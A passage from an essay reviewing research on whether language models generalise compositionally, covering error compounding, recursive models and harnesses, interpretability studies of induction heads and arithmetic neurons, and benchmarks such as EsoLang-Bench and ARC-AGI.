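These results are hard to reconcile with how Zhao and colleagues measure novelty. They prove a bound on the error on new problems that depends on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no problems in common. The distance is 1 both for nine-step chains after training on three-step ones and for new pairs of letter operations, because no test problem appears in training. The models succeeded on one test and failed almost completely on the other, so the distance between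 distributions of whole problems can't explain the difference.

### How errors compound

Even a small error rate per step can ruin a long chain. If a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent and any mistake makes the chain fail, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and about 90 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent. The same improvement raises the length at which half of all chains fail from 69 steps to about 690.

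So failure on long problems doesn't by itself show that a model never learned the rule for combining steps. A model that corrects its mistakes can also do better than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected.

The formula can be checked against Atom-Task. If a model kept the same accuracy per step, its success rate on nine steps would be the cube of its success rate on three steps.

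| Training chains | Actual, 3 steps | Expected, 9 steps | Actual, 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 91.8% | 77.4% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 98.0% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.4% |

All three models did worse than compounding alone would predict, so the individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a list of nine operations, longer than any the models were trained on. The first few steps were therefore slightly out of distribution, most of all for the model trained only on lists of one operation. Later steps may also be harder if duplication has made the string longer.

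### Hiding what a step does not need

Each new step in a chain of thought can draw on everything written so far. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that this is harmful. They compare it with a recursive model, which solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result, the recursive model first computes double(2) = 4 in its own context, then square(4) = 6, and then 6 + 1 = 7.

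Yang and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on expressions like this one. All the models learned from the same solutions, but one kind had access to the complete record and the other only to the current page. No training solution was longer than 595 tokens. Both kinds were right at least 99.6 per cent of the time on new expressions with solutions within that limit, but their accuracy diverged when the solutions were longer.

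| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Picking a digit at random is right about 10 per cent of the time, so the ordinary model did no better than chance beyond about twice its training length.

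The ordinary model could have represented the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer given the whole record can reconstruct the recursive model's input with only a fixed number of extra layers. But the whole record also contains clues that work only in training. They planted one such clue by making the result of a deeply nested subproblem always equal the final answer in training. The ordinary model was perfect on the training distribution, but when they broke the link, it gave the right answer in 7.0 per cent of cases and the subproblem's result in 92.7 per cent. The recursive model's input did not include the clue while it was working out the answer, and its accuracy stayed at 87.3 per cent.

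A preference for simple rules makes this worse. Copying a number is simpler than evaluating an expression, so a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data will copy. The letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues may have the same problem, since the rule "after the cipher, shift" is simpler than reading the second instruction.

This result and the one from Atom-Task both fit the view that a model composes best when the text in front of it contains everything relevant to the next step and little else. Models did worse in Atom-Task when they wrote less, but the reminders there were needed for the next step. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for familiar subproblems inside an unfamiliar larger problem, and their model became less accurate once single pages grew longer than any in training. They also chose how to divide up the expressions, and the training data marked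 where every subproblem began and ended.

### Practising the parts and practising the whole

In all these experiments, the models learned from worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, a model has to find its own steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained this way, one on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on whole sequences of operations. A sequence might start with [1, 2, 3] and require the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

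Both copies were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems of length up to 30. The copy trained on single operations got better at them but improved little on sequences, while the copy trained on sequences improved on both. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. On these problems, the copy trained on single operations had almost perfect accuracy on the individual operations, but its accuracy on the whole problem soon fell to nearly zero. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two other model families and in a small trial where models called software tools.

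They explain it with a bound:

chance of failing the whole ≤ C × error rate on single operations

The factor C compares how often each situation comes up during a whole solution with how often it came up in training. Even if the two match perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows up to 3 per cent failures over 30 steps. But suppose one situation, such as a deletion straight after an insertion, makes up 10 per cent of the steps in real solutions and only 0.1 per cent of training. C is then at least 3,000, and the bound no longer rules out complete failure.

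Atom-Task supports this. The model trained only on single steps solved 22.3 per cent of nine-step chains, while the model trained on three-step chains solved 79.3 per cent, even though both had practised about the same number of steps. A model needs to know the parts, but it also needs some examples of parts being joined.

A model may need to see only a small share of the possible combinations in training to handle most of the rest. In SCAN, Lake and Baroni varied the share of all commands that their network saw. With 1 per cent of the commands in training, it got about 5 per cent of the rest right. With 2 per cent it got 54 per cent right, and with 4 per cent it got 93. According to a review by He and colleagues, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) similarly found that, given enough coverage in training, larger models trained on more data began to solve combinations of tasks they had not seen.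 The same review cites Chang, Park and colleagues, whose study of the limits of pattern matching found that coverage alone is not always sufficient.

The variety of the training examples seems to matter more than the share of possible combinations they cover. Four per cent of SCAN is more than 800 different commands, in which each verb appears with many modifiers, so memorising particular pairings doesn't help a network much. In the letter puzzles, the models saw three of the four pairs, or 75 per cent, and could still use a shortcut.

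The training method also matters. When He and colleagues trained the model on correct solutions in a fixed template, it did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones. Reinforcement learning generalised better to larger problems. Neither method taught the model skills it lacked. Even the model trained on whole sequences improved only modestly on tasks that required an unfamiliar operation.

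### Software that divides the work

Many current systems run a model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that works much like a recursive model. The harness keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes short programs that cut the document into pieces and pass each piece to a fresh copy of a language model. The whole task may then be much longer than anything in training, even though no single copy receives unusual input.

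They used reinforcement learning to train a model on short tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without the harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks, but less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. With the harness, performance on long tasks rose roughly in step with performance on short ones.

Practice on short tasks helped much less on eight harder sets of problems with a different structure, raising the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, running in the harness, from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, propose a way to divide up each type of problem and write artificial practice tasks that required the same division. Training on solutions to those tasks raised the average to 58.5. So the system did learn to decompose difficult problems, but Claude Opus 5.5 had already done much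 of the decomposing.

Their last experiment joined four problems into one, so that the system had to solve each before it could see the next. They chose problems that the trained system solved 97.5 per cent of the time when given separately, a figure that is somewhat inflated because they had picked the problems for being solved reliably. If the four were independent, the system would complete about 90 per cent of the sequences, but it completed 55.2 per cent. This rose to 77.5 per cent when they trained the system to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself after each success, but fell to 47.2 per cent when they gave it only a written hint to do so. As in Atom-Task, the record of earlier work made later steps less reliable.

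Zhang and colleagues describe the individual pieces as "locally in-distribution", a phrase they use loosely for any prompt to which a model can reasonably respond. That definition makes it almost a truism that a system succeeds when all its pieces are in distribution. The more informative finding is that training can teach a model to split an unfamiliar problem into pieces it can handle. This is weaker evidence about novelty than the experiments with models trained from scratch, because the contents of the underlying models' pretraining data are unknown.

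### Carrying out a combination and finding one

These results refute the claim that a statistical learner can only repeat combinations it has seen, but they don't yet amount to middle guesses. In SCAN and Atom-Task, the question names the combination, so a network that reads "jump around left twice" has to carry out an instruction, not form a hypothesis about something unknown. The learner did go beyond its data during training, when it settled on one of the many rules that fitted its examples. But any learner does that, including one that settles on "after the cipher, shift".

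In a middle guess, the observations come first and the guesser has to find the combination that explains them. The geologists who found fish fossils far inland already had the ideas of sea, land and a distant past, and had to combine them in a way that would make the fossils unsurprising. Atom-Task would pose this kind of problem if it were reversed, so that the model was given a string before and after and had to find the operations that turned one into the other. There are 125 possible chains of three operations and nearly two million of nine, and several may fit. None of the experiments above tests this kind of guessing, although a model that can carry out combinations reliably has at least the means to check its candidates.

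It is harder to judge how far this is from a strong guess. Rearranging five operations doesn't produce a new basic operation, but a sufficiently surprising recombination may be hard to distinguish from a new concept, as with Bernoulli's particles.

Xu, Wang and Wang came closer to the backward problem by asking models to state a rule. Each input was a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, and each output was a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks. Each position in the string controlled four cells of the grid. The models saw all 16 possible strings with their grids and had to write a program that produced each grid from its string. Xu, Wang and Wang then counted how many entries each program's table of correspondences needed. A program that uses the rule needs 40, and one that lists the examples needs 320. They converted the count, with a penalty for errors, into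 a score from 100 down to 0.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four cells scattered at random. With scattered cells, its programs still reproduced nearly every example, but only by listing them. GPT-4o scored zero even with rows, because it wrote compact programs that got almost every grid wrong. The best result with scattered cells was 10.0, from Gemini 2.5. Yet a patient person could solve this version by comparing two strings that differ in one letter and noting which four cells change.

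The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores can't be used to judge what current models can do. The test also involves less risk than a real middle guess, because the models saw every possible string. A program that has found the rule and one that lists the examples therefore make the same predictions, and there is no new case on which either could be wrong.

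## What computations statistical training produces inside a model

A model's training score doesn't show whether it has learned a table of answers or a general method. Looking inside the network can help distinguish the two. Anyone with a copy of an openly published model can read every number in it and change any of them while it runs. Researchers have used this access to test the claim that a system trained on statistics can compute only surface statistics.

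### Changing an activation

A transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, at each position in a text, and its layers update these lists one after another. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A small network called an MLP, whose units are called neurons, then processes the list at each position separately.

A neuron can be active whenever the answer to a sum is even without influencing the model's answer, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether it does. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its activations. They then ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with the stored value. If this makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable,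 the answer depends on information that the component carries.

Ablation, a cruder method, replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many problems. Damage to any large part of a network can lower accuracy, so researchers usually ablate the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison. Patching can be a stricter test, because researchers may be able to use a proposed mechanism to predict exactly which wrong answer the patched model will give.

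### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the invented words "zorp mib tel" and, some way further on, "zorp" again. A program that had only counted which words follow which in its training data would have nothing to go on, but many transformers predict "mib". Treating each word as one token, they do it in three steps:

1. In an early layer, an attention head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "mib" now holds a record that "zorp" came just before.
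2. In a later layer, another head, the induction head, compares the current token, the second "zorp", with all these records. The best match is at "mib".
3. The induction head copies "mib" to the current position, which makes it the likeliest next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains the name "induction heads" by analogy with inductive reasoning. It notes that these heads can in some sense work out of distribution, because they rely on patterns in the prompt rather than in the training data.

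Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, examined the weights that carry out the comparison. In a small trained model, they found that the match score was roughly

score ≈ λ × (vector of current token · vector of recorded token)

where λ is a constant and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. For vectors of similar length, this is highest when the two tokens are the same, whichever token it is. The model therefore doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of tokens.

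Song and colleagues trained this model, which had two attention layers and no MLPs, on sequences of 64 tokens. In each sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, surrounded by random filler, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, the segment was 25 tokens long and all tokens were equally common. At first the model learned only which tokens were common, so it improved on familiar sequences but not on the test. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both dropped abruptly, just as the weights of the two layers aligned. A model with one attention layer never learned more than the token frequencies.

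The training objective was the same throughout, but the model learned surface statistics first and a general rule later. Learning the rule also depended on variety in the data. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model failed to learn to copy new ones within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise a small pool. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length requires about four times as much training.

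### Removing induction heads from large models

To test whether large models depend on these heads, Song and colleagues deleted the 50 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads in each of several pretrained models. In one task, the prompt labelled some objects as sports, plants or animals, and the model had to label another. Deleting the heads made little difference. They then replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols, so that the model had to infer from the examples that "#$", for instance, stood for plants. Deleting the same heads now reduced accuracy much more than deleting 50 random heads did. The models had probably encountered the symbols before, but were unlikely to have encountered them as names for plants. Song and colleagues suggest that the models answered the ordinary prompts from memorised facts and needed the induction heads only for the unfamiliar ones.

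They also tested models on school mathematics problems, which the models solve by writing out a chain of thought. One set came from a popular benchmark. They made the other from 12 of the benchmark's problems, randomising the numbers and replacing the names with random strings of symbols.

| Model and problems | Intact | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
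| Llama2-70B, benchmark | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama2-70B, randomised | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B, benchmark | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B, randomised | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Song and colleagues think the models may need induction heads to copy earlier results into later steps. Llama3-70B lost at most one percentage point when they removed only its top 100 induction heads, so it seems to have had spare heads or other ways to do this. Size may explain part of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences, while one with 3 billion got much worse but still beat chance.

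### Two rules and a shortcut

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on two rules. In ABA, the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Each problem gave one complete example followed by two new tokens, and the model had to supply the third. This is harder than copying a sequence, because the model has to recognise the pattern in the example and apply it to new tokens.

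Li and Webb then made the training data misleading by adding what they call role-token bias. Under full bias, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. If colours always play A and animals always play B, for example, a model can take a shortcut by repeating the fourth word when the third is a colour and the fifth word when the third is an animal. In the test, Li and Webb reversed the roles, so the shortcut fails every time.

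| | Words given | Right answer | Shortcut's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, ABA | red cat red, blue dog | blue | blue |
| Training, ABB | red cat cat, blue dog | dog | dog |
| Reversed, ABA | cat red cat, dog blue | dog | blue |
| Reversed, ABB | cat red red, dog blue | blue | dog |

Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and full bias were almost always right on problems like those in training but failed the reversed test. Models with the same vocabulary and no bias generalised well. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test at every level of bias, even though under full bias the shortcut would have fitted all their training data.

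A likely reason is that the shortcut requires the model to learn more as the vocabulary grows. With 10,000 tokens, the model has to learn which half each one belongs to, while the rule for comparing the third token with the first two is the same for any vocabulary. The same bias towards simple rules that leads to shortcuts in uniform data may therefore have led to the general rule here.

Li and Webb also changed the model's activations at the third token, where the example's rule becomes identifiable. They subtracted the average activation for ABA examples and added the average for ABB examples, or the reverse, leaving the words unchanged. They counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, it should nearly always switch. The model almost never switched when trained on 200 examples and always switched when trained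 on 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100, models that had just become accurate switched in 5 per cent of cases if they had learned two rules and in 95 per cent if they had learned ten. Much longer training produced the same mechanism even with small vocabularies.

The network's design mattered less. A plain network without attention switched every time when trained with a vocabulary of 10,000, although it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn the task. Design may have mattered more in the copying experiment, where the one-layer model failed, because the copied segments could start anywhere. Li and Webb's problems, by contrast, always had the same length, with each item in a fixed place.

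Li and Webb call the mechanism symbolic, which is a strong word for a network that distinguishes two rules, and they acknowledge that it reproduces only part of what other researchers have found in pretrained language models. Still, the network learned a relation between tokens, even though the specific tokens in its data were enough to get every answer right.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Large models don't always learn a general method where one exists. Schoolchildren learn to add by working through the digits and carrying, and the training text must explain this method many times. Nikankin and colleagues found no such method in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these neurons matched simple rules of thumb, or heuristics.

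For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to certain digits or remainders. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three boosts. No single neuron computes the answer, and none is reliable by itself.

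When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more. In one model they followed through training, the heuristics developed gradually from early on, and they saw no sign that a different method came before or replaced them. They conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

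They point out two limits. People defined the types of heuristic, so the model's own divisions may be different. The models also receive small numbers (up to about 1,000 in Llama3-8B) as single tokens, which makes it hard to use a method that works digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) nevertheless reports separate groups of neurons for separate digit positions, across a wide range of models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens, and argues that models do arithmetic "not merely through heuristics".

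### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more unified method in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. In their account, a model represents a number as a position along a line and on several circles at once, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps per turn. It adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

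When the researchers patched in activations rebuilt from only this line and these circles, the model recovered its answers nearly as well as it did with the real activations. However, they couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, and they acknowledge that a model may combine rotation with other methods.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not count round a circle of months, although earlier researchers had found that it represents the months that way. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total (14 for "six months after August"), or that total plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. It used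 the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. Twenty-eight neurons in one layer accounted for most of that layer's contribution to the calculation, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

Two of those neurons, one that responds to odd totals and one that responds to even totals, help reconcile this picture with the heuristics. Without them, the model was more likely to give a neighbouring number. Each neuron on its own is a rule of thumb about odd and even, but together they form the circle with two steps, which is one part of a method that covers all the totals tested. So the disagreement over whether these models use heuristics or an algorithm is partly about how much of the network to describe at once.

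It is also partly about how widely the method applies. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the training text may contain most of them, so high accuracy on these sums is weak evidence of a general rule. The use of the same neurons for months and weekdays is better evidence. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) likewise found that Llama-3 models use a shared core of heuristic neurons for sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems.

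Yet a shared mechanism doesn't make a model reliable. In Naganna and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. When it solved an addition or subtraction in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures. They conclude that the failures come from how the neurons are activated, not from separate mechanisms. But the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the answer, so the correction may have worked partly by copying that answer. All these arithmetic studies tested models released between 2021 and 2024, which had to answer without writing out any steps.

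### From a rule to a hypothesis

Models trained on planetary orbits show a similar contrast. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. When it was then fine-tuned to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the part of the data used. The paper concludes that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than Newton's mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer given a long stretch of the orbit as context learns a geometric description of the whole path, as Kepler did, while one given a short stretch learns a local description based on forces, as Newton did.

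The same training objective can therefore produce a lookup table, a collection of heuristics or a general rule, depending on the data, the model's design and the length of training. Premise 2 of the critics' argument is false if it means that a system trained on statistics can compute only surface statistics.

But a general rule inside a model isn't yet a hypothesis about the world. An induction head continues a pattern without producing an explanation for it, so in Peirce's terms it performs induction, not abduction. A network that computes forces from positions comes closer to abduction, because the forces are not in its input. Still, it uses them only to predict the next position, whereas geologists proposed an ancient sea to explain the fish fossils they had found inland.

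## How large models do on tasks unlike their training data

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial language models. To find out whether these models can handle new tasks, testers have altered familiar problems, enlarged old puzzles, chosen rarely used programming languages and kept test items secret. Each method leaves some doubt about how new the tasks were.

### Familiar problems with one thing changed

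Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made "counterfactual" tasks by changing one rule in tasks that models already did well. In one, the models had to add in base nine, where 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. In another, the knights and bishops on a chessboard swapped starting squares, and the model had to say whether an opening was legal. The prompt stated the new rule, and the researchers added simpler questions to check that the model had understood it. GPT-4 and the other models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Their skill at arithmetic was therefore partly general and partly tied to the bases they had seen most often.

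In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a public dataset into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, although GPT-4o, one of the strongest, lost almost none. Accuracy fell much further when an irrelevant remark was added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. School problems seldom contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number.

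Both studies tested models that are now two or more generations old. Their method is still useful because comparing scores on two versions of a problem reveals a dependence on familiar material that a single score would not show.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made as large as needed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The paper compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that don't. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size all the models failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of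 thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, raised two main objections. The first was that the Apple researchers had counted unsolvable cases as failures. In one puzzle, the model had to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The second objection was about the length of the answers, since the models had to write out every move and the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table assumes 10 tokens per move and a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right.

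| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, a full list of moves no longer fits once a puzzle has 13 discs, which explains failure on the largest puzzles. But the models were already failing with fewer discs, and errors adding up over many moves could account for much of that. In the reply's test, models could handle 15 discs by writing a short program that prints the moves. This isn't strong evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks.

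Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible cases, reasoning models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. So the claim of a general collapse was wrong, but the models of 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, cite a study from early 2026 in which the problem persisted. Leading models had to recognise a type of mathematical function built up in layers, and their score fell from about 1.0, the maximum, with two layers to about 0.2 with 100.

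### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

To test models on familiar content in an unfamiliar form, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to classic algorithms. They asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or intellectual challenges. In Brainfuck, for instance, programs are written with only eight symbols, including commands to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Printing the letter A takes 65 plus signs followed by a full stop, unless the programmer builds a loop.

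Any problem a programmer can solve in Python also has a solution in these languages, but there is little code in them to learn from. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, lists about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects, and about 62,000 times as many Python projects as projects in Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. Developers also have little reason to train a model on languages with no commercial use. A model may still have seen these languages, particularly Brainfuck, which is well known among programmers.

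Sharma and Chopra tested five models. The prompt included the language's documentation and, in some conditions, three solved examples. Other conditions allowed up to five rounds of correction using error messages from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. They counted a problem as solved only if the model's program passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2 per cent of the problems, and none solved any outside the easiest quarter. The solved examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average.

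Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the scarcity of training data. They answer the objection that the languages are simply hard by pointing out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on known algorithms. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a person who can prove theorems may still find Brainfuck exhausting. The paper's figures also fit the scarcity explanation imperfectly. Befunge-98 runs instructions in four directions around a grid, and Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects on GitHub, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need an artificial language whose presence in the training data they could control.

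Within months, tools had changed the scores greatly. The EsoLang-Bench website reports that the best agent in the original tests, OpenAI's Codex, solved 13.8 per cent of the Brainfuck problems. An agent is a model running in software that lets it edit files and run programs. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (June 2026) gave newer agents unlimited use of the interpreter and three submissions per problem. They left out Unlambda, the fifth language, because its interpreter was slow. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

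| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best prompting result | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The agents often succeeded by writing a program in another language that generated the unfamiliar code. To add two integers in Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, and it failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working code. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6.

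These agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and solved that, as sceptics can object. But nobody told them to, and working out that a problem in Brainfuck is better treated as a problem in Python is itself a useful discovery. The strategy was also hard to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and still solved 12 when given written advice describing the strategy. With a library of working Python helpers, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved only 7 even with the library.

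On a common test of ordinary software work, the six agents in this study scored between 73 and 80 per cent. On the esoteric languages their averages ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 per cent, so agents with similar scores on familiar work differed greatly in how well they adapted. It is also risky to infer a permanent limit from a low score, because GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem when it had to answer from the documentation with at most five corrections, but solved all of them when it could experiment freely.

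Still, the test provides less evidence about guessing than its difficulty suggests. The rules of Brainfuck are public, so an agent has to apply them and find its own mistakes rather than infer the rules. Its middle guesses are mostly about why a program failed.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet published the original set of ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on the annual competition, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024.

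*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) credits the later rise to models that reason at length before they answer, and reports that models without this ability still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. The average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every one.

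Some of these puzzles require the solver to treat a shape as a symbol. In a simplified, invented example, a key along the top of the grid shows a blue shape with one hole and a green shape with two. Below it are several grey shapes, and the solver must give each one the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. Suppose that in all the worked examples, the grey shapes with two holes are also the larger ones. "Colour the large shapes green" then fits the examples just as well. A solver choosing between the two rules is making a middle guess, and one who chooses the size rule will fail when a large shape has only one hole.

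The foundation keeps its official test puzzles private and tries to make them unlike one another and unlike anything on the web. It now thinks this was not enough. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new, but the model would have trained on so many similar ones that it would need to adapt very little.

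The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers. The foundation didn't mention ARC in its prompt or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is good evidence that the model's training data included many ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show that the data included the rule of the puzzle the model was solving. Training on generated puzzles does seem to help. The winners of the 2025 competition used it, along with further training during the test, to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model.

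### Did the models find the intended rule?

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

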